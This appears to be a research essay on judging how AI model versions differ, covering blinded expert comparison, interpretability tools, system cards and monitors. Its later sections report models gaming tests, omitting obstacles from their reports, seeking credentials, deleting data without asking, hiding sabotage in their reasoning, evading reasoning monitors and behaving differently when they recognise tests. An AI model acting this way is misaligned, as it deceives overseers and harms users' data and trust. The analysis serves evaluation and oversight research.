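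Blinding an expert to the intended behaviour can make her reports more reliable even if she notices fewer real changes. Suppose that 10 of 100 updates make a real difference. An expert who knows the intended behaviour notices 70% of the real changes but also reports a change in 30% of the other updates, so only about one in five of her reports is right, as in the earlier example of sham pairs. A blinded expert notices only 50% of the real changes but reports a change in just 10% of the other updates. She makes 5 correct reports and 9 false ones, so over a third of her reports are right.

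*Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes Bill Thompson's reply to this objection. His analysis shows that irrelevant information can lower an examiner's threshold for declaring a match and markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. A false alarm about a chatbot usually does much less harm than a wrongful conviction, so the case for eventually giving the expert the full context is stronger for checkpoint comparison. Releasing that context in stages lets the developer keep the expert's observations from before and after, and treat the two sets differently. It takes roughly twice as long, though, and some experts may defend a poor first description because they have put it in writing.

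The developer can also write down its predictions before anyone reads the answers. These should be specific, such as "more likely to recommend a doctor when a user reports chest pain", because a vague prediction like "better tone" would fit almost any result. If a blinded expert who hasn't seen the predictions describes one of the predicted changes, that is much stronger evidence than the same description from someone who has seen them. The list will miss changes that nobody expected, such as the goblins at OpenAI, so experts should remain free to report anything. Any differences that weren't predicted should then be tested on new answers.

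A developer could measure how much its announcements influence its own experts by attaching a fictitious announcement to some sham pairs. If experts call the "new" version warmer in 10% of sham pairs with no announcement, and in 35% when told it was trained to be warmer, the announcement accounts for 25 percentage points. This test requires some deception, which the developer would have to explain afterwards, and its experts might be slower to believe the next real announcement.

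### Mistaking a real change for imagination

Developers can easily use this evidence to dismiss complaints, including some that are right. OpenAI's testers were right to be uneasy about GPT-4o, and Claude Code really had got worse, even if many users were wrong about Anthropic's motive.

A biased report can still be informative. A tester who dislikes change might complain after 60% of updates that make the model worse and 30% of those that don't. If one update in five makes the model worse, a complaint from this tester raises the probability that the latest update did so from 20% to 33%. A 33% chance is too low to justify withdrawing the update, but it easily justifies spending an afternoon counting examples.

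The placebo experiments support this too. Kosch and colleagues found that, after the first experiment, people's ratings of their own performance had a correlation of 0.40 with their actual scores, and the correlation was similar in all three groups. Belief in the AI raised some people's ratings, but people who scored higher still tended to rate themselves higher.

The people who assess complaints also have expectations. Engineers who spent a month on an update expect it to be an improvement, and may dismiss a vague complaint as nostalgia. One remedy is to blind the assessors too. A developer could collect complaints from the weeks before and after an update, remove the dates and any mention of the version, and ask someone outside the team to count how many describe each fault. If "forgets what I told it" appears in 4 of 200 complaints before the update and 19 of 200 after it, the users have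 probably noticed a real change.

Disappointment can also make people exaggerate faults. Kosch and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers showed people favourable ratings of a game before they played it. If the game was unenjoyable, those people rated it lower than they otherwise would have. Users who have read that a new model is a breakthrough may exaggerate a small fault in the same way, though the developer still needs to fix it.

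## Whether evidence from inside the model agrees

Testers' expectations can affect how they interpret a model's answers, but not the numbers the model computes. Researchers with access to those numbers can look for a reported change without relying on impressions of the answers. In the AlphaZero study, McGrath and colleagues examined the network's internals over the same period of training that Kramnik described, so readers can compare the two accounts.

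### Probes and value regression

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict a human concept from a network's activations. AlphaZero's network processes a chess position in 20 layers, each producing 16,384 activations. One concept was whether a player could capture the opponent's queen. To test whether a layer held this information, the researchers fitted a weighted sum of its activations to up to 100,000 positions from human games, then tested it on new ones. They repeated this for every layer at many checkpoints, starting with the untrained network, so any rise in accuracy had to come from training. For many concepts, accuracy stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly.

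Information about king safety could be present in the activations without affecting how the network evaluates a position. The study's value regression comes closer to testing this, because it predicts the evaluation itself. The network rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and the regression estimates that rating as

v̂ = tanh(**w**ᵀ**c** + *b*).

Here **c** is a list of six scores that the conventional engine Stockfish gives the position: material, imbalance, king safety, mobility, threats and space. The formula multiplies each score by its weight in **w**, adds the results and a constant *b*, and applies tanh to keep the total between −1 and 1. The researchers put the six scores on a common scale and fitted new weights at each checkpoint. A large weight on material means the network's evaluation rises steeply when a player has more of it.

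Suppose a player is one unit ahead on material but two units behind on king safety, and *b* is zero. Using invented weights for illustration, an early checkpoint with 0.8 for material and 0.1 for king safety gives an estimate of tanh(0.8 − 0.2), or 0.54, which is a comfortable advantage. A later checkpoint with weights of 0.9 and 0.4 gives tanh(0.9 − 0.8), or 0.10, which is nearly level. The early checkpoint would therefore readily accept a sacrifice that exposed its king.

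No weight differed significantly from zero at the start of training. The weights for material and space were the first to do so, at 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps but did not rise substantially until 32,000. Imbalance had a very small weight at 32,000 steps, which soon fell back to about zero.

The order is more certain for some concepts than for others. In an earlier preprint of the study, McGrath and colleagues wrote that the network begins to use material at 16,000 steps and that space emerges late. Some of the difference between the two versions may come from asking when a weight is distinguishable from zero rather than when it becomes large. Both versions put material before king safety, the part of the order that matters most for Kramnik's account.

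### Kramnik's descriptions beside the regression

| Versions | Kramnik's main point | What the regression shows | How well they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16k and 32k | The newer version understands material | The network mostly learns the importance of material between 10k and 30k steps | Well |
| 32k and 64k | The newer version understands king safety in imbalanced positions | King safety, threats and mobility all gain weight from 32k | In timing, but not specifically on king safety |
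| 64k and 128k | The newer version knows which attacks will work | Piece values settle near the usual ones by about 128k | Hardly at all |

The evidence from inside the model agrees best with the first comparison, between the 16k and 32k versions. The 16k version comes from the middle of the period when material gained importance, and the 32k version from just after it. A separate regression on piece counts complicates this a little, because the relative values of the pieces did not settle until about 128,000 training steps. The 32k version's "solid grasp" of material may have meant only that its grasp was good enough to beat the 16k version every time.

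For the second pairing, three regression weights rose together. This supports Kramnik's remark that the newer version was somewhat stronger in all respects at least as well as it supports his emphasis on king safety. He may have singled out king safety because it decided the games, but the regression can't show that. His summaries do not mention mobility.

Some of the apparent agreement is only verbal. By "imbalanced positions", Kramnik meant positions in which the two sides have different advantages. Stockfish's "imbalance" score compares the numbers of each type of piece and, for example, rewards a player who has two bishops against a bishop and a knight. The regression's weight on imbalance was close to zero, which would contradict Kramnik if the two terms meant the same thing. McGrath and colleagues also blur a distinction when they summarise the middle stage as "issues around mobility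 (king safety, attack, and defense)". Mobility and king safety are separate scores in the regression. Mobility depends on how many squares the pieces attack, while king safety depends on things such as the pawns sheltering the king.

The third description concerns whether the network is right about a particular attack, which the regression doesn't measure. The weight on king safety shows only how much the evaluation depends on king safety. A version that launched hopeless attacks might have too large a weight on king safety, and its successor might improve by reducing that weight. Kramnik also saw less change in positional play and endgames. The six scores leave out Stockfish's separate score for pawn structure, a large part of positional play, and each one blends middlegame and endgame values, so the regression neither supports nor undermines this part of his account.

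### Why the agreement is weaker than it looks

The programmers who wrote Stockfish learned from the same chess tradition as Kramnik, so the regression could miss the same unfamiliar ideas he could. It could have missed many, because when the researchers split the activations into patterns without using human concepts, they could not explain most of the patterns they found in the later layers.

The shared tradition also makes the order easy to predict. Someone could ask ten strong players who had never seen the games to guess the order in which a self-taught program would learn chess concepts. If eight said "material, then king safety", Kramnik's agreement with the regression on that order would be little extra evidence.

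Probes show only correlation, so a concept they detect may play little part in the evaluation. For example, probes could detect imbalance in the network's early layers but not in its last one, and imbalance had almost no weight in the evaluation. A probe may also be detecting something that tends to accompany the concept, rather than the concept itself. Researchers would normally check by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed, but this is difficult in chess. If moving a queen would expose its own king to check, for instance, they cannot remove the opponent's chance to capture the queen without changing much else in the position.

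Even a falling score is ambiguous. As AlphaZero grew stronger, its activations at first matched Stockfish's assessment of threats more closely, then less closely. AlphaZero probably still represented threats, but it may have come to evaluate them differently from Stockfish, or to encode them in a way that a weighted sum of its activations can't recover.

The agreement on material is more convincing because the regression used positions from human games and averaged the results of three training runs, whereas Kramnik studied games from a single run. A quirk of those games could have misled him but would not have affected the regression.

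### Comparing the insides of language models

Language models have no counterpart to Stockfish's list of concepts, so researchers often try to extract the concepts from the activations. A sparse autoencoder approximates the activations **x** at one point in a text as

**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …,

where each **d** is a fixed direction and each *f* is the strength of one feature. Training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero for any given word. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the passages in which it is strong. To compare two checkpoints, they can run both on the same text and see which features have become stronger or weaker.

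A crosscoder, which Lindsey and others introduced in 2024, learns features for two models at once. Each feature has one direction for model A and one for model B, and the ratio

‖**d**ᴬ‖ / (‖**d**ᴬ‖ + ‖**d**ᴮ‖)

compares their lengths. A ratio near 1 suggests that only model A has the feature, and a ratio near one half suggests that both do. The method can go wrong because the pressure to use few features may shrink one direction to zero even when that model does use the feature. As *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) explains, a concept that the older model already had can then look new.

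Looking only for new features could also miss most of what an update does. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) summarises research finding that further training mainly adjusts mechanisms a model already has. An expert might correctly report that a chatbot has become more cautious even though the model has no new feature for caution.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared models from different developers using a modified crosscoder that reserves some features for each model. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen, one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama, and one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. To test these labels, they changed the strength of each feature and read the models' answers. Strengthening the Llama feature produced claims of American superiority,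 and adjusting the Qwen feature turned censorship on and off. Weakening the Llama feature had no interpretable effect, so the evidence for that label is less complete.

The pair suggest that such methods could have flagged the sycophancy in the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which is plausible but untested. On artificial data with known answers, their crosscoder found more of the real differences than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually reported more false ones too. Their crosscoder reserves features for each model even when the two models are identical, so internal methods need sham pairs too.

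Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used a simpler method. They ran a model and a further-trained copy on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated the average difference into related words, and also added it to the copy's activations to see what the copy would write. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments", although the web texts were unrelated to finance.

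An AI investigator was tested on 33 models with planted changes. When it had the internal evidence and could ask both versions of a model five questions, it identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. Without the internal evidence, it did so for 39%, even with fifty questions. It got most of the details right for 30% of the models with the evidence and 1% without it.

These planted changes were unusually easy to find, however, because all the training examples for a given change shared a theme. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the investigator could no longer reliably identify even the subject. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace. Most product updates probably resemble that broad training more than narrow training on risky investments, so we can't infer much from the 91% figure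 about how often internal evidence would confirm an expert's account of a normal release.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which some parts kept their random starting values. On tests of how well the features preserve a model's predictions, the partly random versions did only modestly worse. A version that allowed small adjustments to the random directions matched and sometimes beat the fully trained ones. When the researchers used the five most useful features to predict a concept, the gap between the ordinary and partly random versions was 3% to 8%. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that a feature labelled "flattery" corresponds to anything the model uses. A more convincing test is to alter the feature, see whether flattery changes, and compare the result with the effect of altering random features.

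### What system cards report

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes one of the few published cases in which a developer compared checkpoints' internals as well as their behaviour before a release. As training went on, the model said more often in behavioural tests that it was being tested. Researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare an early post-training checkpoint with the final one. On scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that had strengthened most. For one set of scenarios, the researchers measured activations only on the prompt, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not explain the increase.

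The internal evidence agreed with the behavioural evidence, and it also changed how another result should be interpreted. The final model misbehaved in none of 100 such scenarios, and an expert would reasonably have called it better behaved than the early checkpoint. When the researchers suppressed activations associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios, depending on what they suppressed. Suppressing ten random features produced no misconduct. Some of the good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on the model recognising the test. This wasn't the whole explanation, because the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios with nothing suppressed. In a separate test about financial crimes, misconduct stayed at zero even with suppression.

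The card's evidence on sycophancy is less persuasive. Behavioural tests showed that sycophancy had fallen, and Anthropic linked this to stronger features for factual explanation. But the feature with the second-largest increase on the same test was "helpful, accommodating assistant responses", which someone expecting more sycophancy could have cited as easily. Other features in the top ten represented word fragments and the start of users' messages. With such a varied list, an analyst who already knows how the behaviour changed can usually find something that fits.

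The researchers also exaggerated the differences between versions using the models' output probabilities. Before a model picks a token, it gives every candidate a score called a logit. The researchers calculated

amplified logit = new + α(new − old),

so a larger α pushes the model further in the direction in which it has already changed. If the old version gives a word a probability of 1% and the new one gives it 2%, setting α to 1 raises it to roughly 4%. The amplified model mentioned being tested more often and was also blunter, sometimes telling mistaken users that it would offer "a reality check". In its card for the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that sycophancy had fallen again but that excessively discouraging or moralising answers had become slightly more common than in Sonnet 4.6. One such sequence may be a coincidence, but it suggests that amplification could give testers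 an early idea of what to look for.

Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview shows that a clear change in behaviour can be hard to explain from a model's internals. Researchers took transcripts in which the model had misbehaved, cut them off just before the misconduct, and had versions of the model from before and after post-training continue them. The later version cheated on tasks and overstepped its instructions more often, but was slightly less deceptive. Anthropic struggled to attribute these changes to particular features, partly because the same feature could affect behaviour differently at different points in training. In some cases, searching the training data for telltale phrases and commands was more informative.

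A stronger feature can make the related behaviour less common. In one episode, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials that its user had not given it. When researchers moderately strengthened a feature for "unsafe and risky code", the model searched less, because it more often recognised the task as unsafe and refused. An analyst who saw only that this feature was stronger could not tell whether the model had become more reckless or more careful.

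Internal methods may also disagree with one another. The researchers used a probe and a tool that turns activations into short written descriptions to detect whether Mythos Preview recognised tests without saying so. The two methods' results were only weakly correlated. If an expert's description matches one method's results but not the other's, a developer who reports only the match will make the evidence look stronger than it is.

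### Four possible outcomes

An expert and an internal analyst may both report a particular change, or only one of them may, or neither. The table gives an example with invented rates, in which there is a 20% prior chance that the newer version has become more cautious. If it has, the expert reports the change 60% of the time and the analyst 50%. If it hasn't, the expert still reports it 10% of the time and the analyst 20%. The example assumes that their mistakes are independent.

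| Who reports more caution | Chance that it is true | Reasonable next step |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 79% | Measure how large the change is |
| Only the expert | 48% | Count cautious answers in new material |
| Only the analyst | 22% | Write prompts that should bring out the difference |
| Neither | 6% | Report that these methods found no change |

When the expert and the analyst both report the change, the developer has good reason to take it seriously, provided they reached their conclusions separately. If both had read the same announcement, and the analyst repeated every false report the expert made, the 79% would fall to 43%.

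If the expert reports a change that the internal analysis does not detect, and a count on new answers confirms it, the behaviour has still changed. The analysis may have missed the cause, or the cause may lie outside the model. For example, if a developer changes only the system prompt, both versions will produce identical activations on identical text. Finding no internal difference would then help the developer work out where to look.

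If only the analyst examining the model's internals reports a change, the developer should not yet tell users that the model behaves differently. The change may still matter, as with the planted assumption about users' gender that hardly ever appeared in ordinary answers. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos Preview, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs that it recognised a test. In most of those turns it didn't say so, so a person reading them would have had little evidence of this. But Anthropic saw no obvious difference in how well the model behaved in the scenarios where these signs were most common, so the internal finding alone did not establish a difference in behaviour.

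When neither the expert nor the analyst reports a change, the strength of that evidence depends on how reliably their methods detect changes. In the example, both would miss a real increase in caution one time in five. They would both miss it more often if they had trouble recognising the same kinds of change.

### A fairer test

If the people comparing an expert's answers with internal evidence already knew both, their comparisons can't show how often the two agree. Even honest comparisons produce many matches by chance. Suppose there are thirty broad kinds of change, such as changes in warmth, caution or length. If an expert lists five at random and an analyst lists ten, they will have at least one in common 89% of the time.

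A better test would use about ten pairs of checkpoints, including a few sham pairs and some with planted changes that the organisers had diluted with unrelated training data. The experts would go first, reading unlabelled answers and submitting up to five specific differences per pair, each with a direction and a level of confidence. The organisers would then lock those descriptions so that nobody could reword them to fit later findings.

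The analysts would work without seeing the descriptions, the developer's announcement or any answers from the models. They would examine both checkpoints' activations on the same fixed texts, because activations on a model's own answers could just reflect the words the experts had read. They would label the features before learning which had changed, and submit their findings in the same form and under the same limit.

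A third party would receive the experts' ten sets of descriptions and the analysts' ten reports in random order and try to match each set to its report. Guessing would produce one correct match on average, and four or more only about 2% of the time. Vague descriptions would not improve the score, because they would fit every report equally well. A second scorer should repeat the matching independently.

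The organisers should also test every description on new answers. Otherwise, an expert who made the same mistake as the analysts would score as well as if both had been right, and an expert who found a real change the analysts missed would appear to have failed.

Chess would be a good place to start because the versions can play as many new games as the organisers need. McGrath and colleagues did not release AlphaZero's network, so outsiders can't rerun the original comparison, but they could use an open-source engine that also learns by self-play, such as Leela Chess Zero. For language models, the K2 Team's published checkpoints would let outside researchers run the whole test without a developer's permission.

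## Whether the method can keep up with frontier model updates

A careful expert comparison takes time, because the organisers must generate answers, hide the labels, add sham pairs and test each description on new material. The companies with the most capable models now sometimes release a new version within three weeks of the last.

### How often new versions appear

Developers usually publish a system card, or safety report, with each important model, and the cards' dates show how quickly versions follow one another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) appeared on 12 November 2025, and OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) introduced GPT-5.2 29 days later. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026 and GPT-5.6 in June, at first as a limited preview.

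The pace increased in the autumn. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and added GPT-6 Sol and Luna to it on 22 September. It updated those two on 7 October (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, 2026). GPT-6.1 Terra followed on 26 October (OpenAI, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026), and OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. The average gap between these five dates was 19 days.

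Anthropic made nine model releases in about seven months of 2026. It released Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, Opus 4.7 nine days later, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The 5.1 versions came out in September and the 5.2 versions on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The other four releases were Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

These counts leave out changes to system prompts and settings, as well as the checkpoints that developers test internally and never release.

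### How much reading one update takes

Suppose a developer recruits five raters in each of ten domains, and each rater compares 100 pairs of answers at ten minutes a pair. Each update would then require 50,000 minutes of rating, or about 830 hours. Each of the 50 raters would work about 17 hours, so the panel could finish within three working days. Repeating this every 19 days would take about 16,000 hours a year, roughly the work of nine full-time employees.

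A large developer can afford that, but it will have more trouble finding fifty specialists who are free in the same week, just before a launch whose date may move. The method can't keep up with very frequent updates. Cursor can ship a checkpoint every five hours, and at that pace about 170 people would have to be reading at every moment.

Agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools, produce much more for an expert to examine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports simulations in which the new model took roughly 40 minutes per computer task and GPT-5.6 Sol took roughly 75, so watching both in real time would take about 115 minutes. The professionals who graded finished documents and spreadsheets for GDPval averaged more than an hour per comparison. The table uses the same 50 raters, each comparing 100 pairs.

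| What the expert examines | Minutes per pair | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|
| Chat answers | 10 | 830 |
| Finished documents and spreadsheets | 60 | 5,000 |
| Two agent runs, watched in real time | 115 | 9,600 |

Watching the agent runs would take each rater nearly five working weeks, by which time OpenAI might have released another model. Experts can skip through a recording to save time, but they could miss the one line in a very long log where the agent deletes a file.

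Organisers can cover more pairs in the same hours by having raters share fewer of them. If all five raters in a domain read the same 100 pairs, the panel measures agreement well but covers only 100 pairs. If they share 20 pairs and each reads 80 others, they cover 420. For a behaviour that appears in one answer in a thousand, the chance that the newer version's answers include an example rises from about 10% to 34%.

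### Learning from a stronger model

Kramnik understood chess better than the early versions of AlphaZero he was judging. Experts who assess frontier models increasingly lack that advantage and may dismiss an improvement they don't understand. But people can often recognise a good idea they would never have found. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes an attempt to teach grandmasters such ideas.

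The researchers looked for positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the weaker. In each position, the researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected. They then searched for a direction **v** in the network's activations that satisfied

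**v** · **z**⁺ₜ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻ₜ

at every step *t*, where **z**⁺ₜ is the activations on the chosen line and **z**⁻ₜ is the activations on a rejected one. They preferred directions that used few activations, and treated each as a candidate concept.

The researchers tried to teach each candidate concept to an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero using example positions, and discarded the 97.6% that were not useful for teaching. They then discarded 27.1% of the rest because those concepts were not clearly more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

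Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each was given puzzles built around three or four concepts, without being told what the concepts were. They first tried to find AlphaZero's move in each puzzle, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
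| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. The article gives individual gains of 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points, although 7 out of 15 would make the last gain 9 points. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the article suggests. The article reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But that standard error is too small for 13 concepts with eight gains, three ties and two losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. Calculated across the concepts in the usual way, it must be at least 0.32, so the average gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero.

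The grandmaster study also had no control group, so the grandmasters may have learned only to look for strange moves, as the researchers acknowledge. The researchers did include a control when they taught the AlphaZero checkpoints, and networks trained on randomly chosen positions improved much less than those trained on examples of a concept. A second group of grandmasters could have served as a similar control by studying AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles.

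In one chess puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into a small pawn move, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and come out better. Without that weakness, White would be lost. If one model version chose the first square and another chose the second, an expert could easily call it a difference in style and miss the pawn move that the second choice provoked.

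### Whether experts can learn to see a change

The grandmasters learned to find moves, whereas experts comparing checkpoints have to describe how two versions differ. Even the researchers struggled to put the concepts into words without oversimplifying. An expert who studied labelled examples might therefore learn to detect a change without being able to describe it.

Teaching experts to spot differences between language models seems worth trying, since simple hints helped people tell image generators apart. A developer could give half its experts 30 labelled pairs from the two versions under test, and the other half 30 labelled pairs from unrelated versions. Both groups would then judge new, unlabelled pairs, including sham pairs from a single version. If the first group noticed more real changes without reporting more false ones, the examples would have taught them something about the versions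 under test.

Choosing prompts on which the two versions disagree, as the chess researchers did, would make the lessons more efficient, but the developer would still need random prompts to measure how often the versions disagree. Some of what the experts learned would be out of date by the next release.

### Faults that are subtle or rare

As models improve, their remaining mistakes can become harder to spot. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

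METR estimates how long a person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR doesn't consider either figure reliable. An expert who saw only the finished work and missed the cheating would have greatly overestimated how much the model had improved.

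Omissions create a similar problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. An expert can't spot these omissions by reading the report alone. Software could list every error message from the log beside the report, so the expert could check which ones the model had mentioned. This would take longer than reading only the report, but far less time than reading the whole log.

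Detecting rare harms takes many samples, however carefully experts read each one. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new final turn for each one, while another model simulated the software tools' responses. According to OpenAI, an automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's as serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. A difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

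An expert who read 100 of these tasks would have only a 13% chance of seeing a flagged turn from Sol and a 6% chance from Astra. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between the two rates, the expert would need to read about 30,000 tasks from each model. Testing on real users has the same weakness. OpenAI reported that its A/B tests of GPT-5.1 had wide error bars on harmful responses to vulnerable users, because such responses were extremely rare and the tests were fairly small.

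### Models that recognise a test

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At GPT-6 Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 50.6%. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

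A newer version that recognises tests more often can look better even when nothing else has changed. Suppose two versions misbehave in 10% of cases when they don't recognise a test and never when they do. If the older version recognises 27.7% of tests and the newer one 41.1%, an expert will see misbehaviour in 7.2% of the older version's answers and 5.9% of the newer one's. The expert would correctly report that the newer version behaved better in the test, but users might see no improvement.

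In a simulated research task run by Apollo, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about whether Astra was well aligned, because the model so often recognised tests and the testing period was short.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't state whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly. The model often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI couldn't tell how much this influenced its actions. If Astra attacked only because it thought the targets were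 fake, the test would overstate the danger to real targets.

Experts can reduce the problem by comparing versions on records of ordinary work instead of inventing test scenarios. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of tasks, which was far below the rates in Apollo's tests but above Sol's 2.8% and the 0.76% in the original records. When another model was asked to pick the real record from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

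Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than Sol across the full set of tasks, and about 57% fewer on tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test. This is good evidence that test awareness expressed in the reasoning doesn't explain the improvement, but the models may have recognized tests without saying so. Earlier research on Claude found that suppressing internal signs of test recognition could bring misconduct back, but someone who only reads a model's answers can't run that check.

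Mowshowitz argues that if models get better at recognising tests, similar scores on the same tests mean that developers are losing ground. This is plausible but hard to verify, since scores can also stay the same because the model hasn't changed. METR makes a related point about GPT-5.6 Sol, whose fairly open misbehaviour it found reassuring because OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less. If an expert reports that a model has stopped cheating, the model could have improved or could be hiding its cheating better.

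### Letting AI systems read first

Experts would have less to read if an AI system read everything first and they checked only what it selected. In OpenAI's simulation, 107 serious flags came from more than 54,000 tasks. If five experts each spent ten minutes on every flag, they would need 89 hours in total, about a tenth of the 830 hours in the earlier example.

OpenAI used this division of labour to compare GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 Thinking. A monitor flagged misbehaviour in both models' work on the same tasks, and the researchers grouped the flagged cases by situation and harmful action. After human review, the groups covered 86.4% of the flags. OpenAI could then describe the kinds of specific change that expert comparison should identify, and give counts for them. GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored users' limits on what code it could change, and took action when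 users had only asked a question.

The same card shows how much the result depends on the monitor. The monitor rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and people mainly review cases rated 3 or 4. It gave a rating of at least 3 in 97.6% of repeated runs on 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled as 3s, and 69% of the time on 63 borderline cases.

The monitor did much worse when the type of misbehaviour was unfamiliar. OpenAI tested this by rerunning the monitor with each known category removed from its instructions. It gave 95% of the serious cases a score of at least 2, but gave fewer than half a 3. More than half of the serious cases of a new kind might therefore never reach a person, and these are the cases it is most important for an expert comparison to find.

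Reviewing the lower ratings too would restore much of the original workload. In the GPT-6 Astra simulation, about 7,400 of the new model's tasks received a 1 or 2, and one person would need more than 1,200 hours to read them at ten minutes each. OpenAI has been developing further stages that send unusual low-rated cases to reviewers, which would help if those stages can identify the unusual cases.

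AuditBench and tests by Kempf and colleagues showed that other automated auditors also make mistakes. Anthropic reported that its automated assessment found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to that of Opus 4.8. The overall level could be similar even if one kind of misbehaviour had increased and another had decreased.

A person who checks the monitor's selections may miss the same things it does. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 answered medical questions that included the patient's own diagnosis. The model's written reasoning was cautious about that diagnosis and didn't visibly rely on it, so the monitor marked it as unused. OpenAI's researchers read these cases and thought the monitor's result was reasonable. Yet across many answers, the model was more likely to choose a diagnosis when the patient had suggested it, a pattern that no single transcript showed. A panel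 of doctors reading the same reasoning could easily have made the same mistake.

Models can also leave less for a monitor to read. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra was less likely than earlier models to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Telling it that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning, which occasionally let it evade a monitor that read only its reasoning. Reading the reasoning is still useful, though. Forkast reports that when AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol's willingness to continue sabotage, the model reasoned about the sabotage without disclosing it in 76% of the cases in which it went ahead. An expert who read only its messages to the user would have had little chance of noticing.

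Experts should read some material the monitor didn't select. If a monitor catches 80% of serious cases and experts confirm 90% of those, the two together find 72%, and even perfect experts could raise that only to 80%. A random sample of unflagged cases can show whether the monitor is missing a lot, but not that it is missing nothing. If experts read 300 unflagged tasks and find no serious fault, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 500 missed cases among 50,000 tasks.

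A monitor from another developer might also help, since it would be less likely to share the tested model's tendencies. Developers could measure this by giving both monitors the same transcripts with known faults and counting the faults that each missed and the other caught.

### What outside experts receive

Developers' staff can work with a new model for weeks, but outsiders usually get much less time. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and could read its reasoning on two of those days. Completing 830 hours of reading in three eight-hour days would take 35 people.

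Outsiders may also lack a suitable earlier version for comparison. Apollo couldn't read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it compared Astra's awareness of tests with that of GPT-5.5, the model before Sol. Any change could have happened between GPT-5.5 and Sol or between Sol and Astra.

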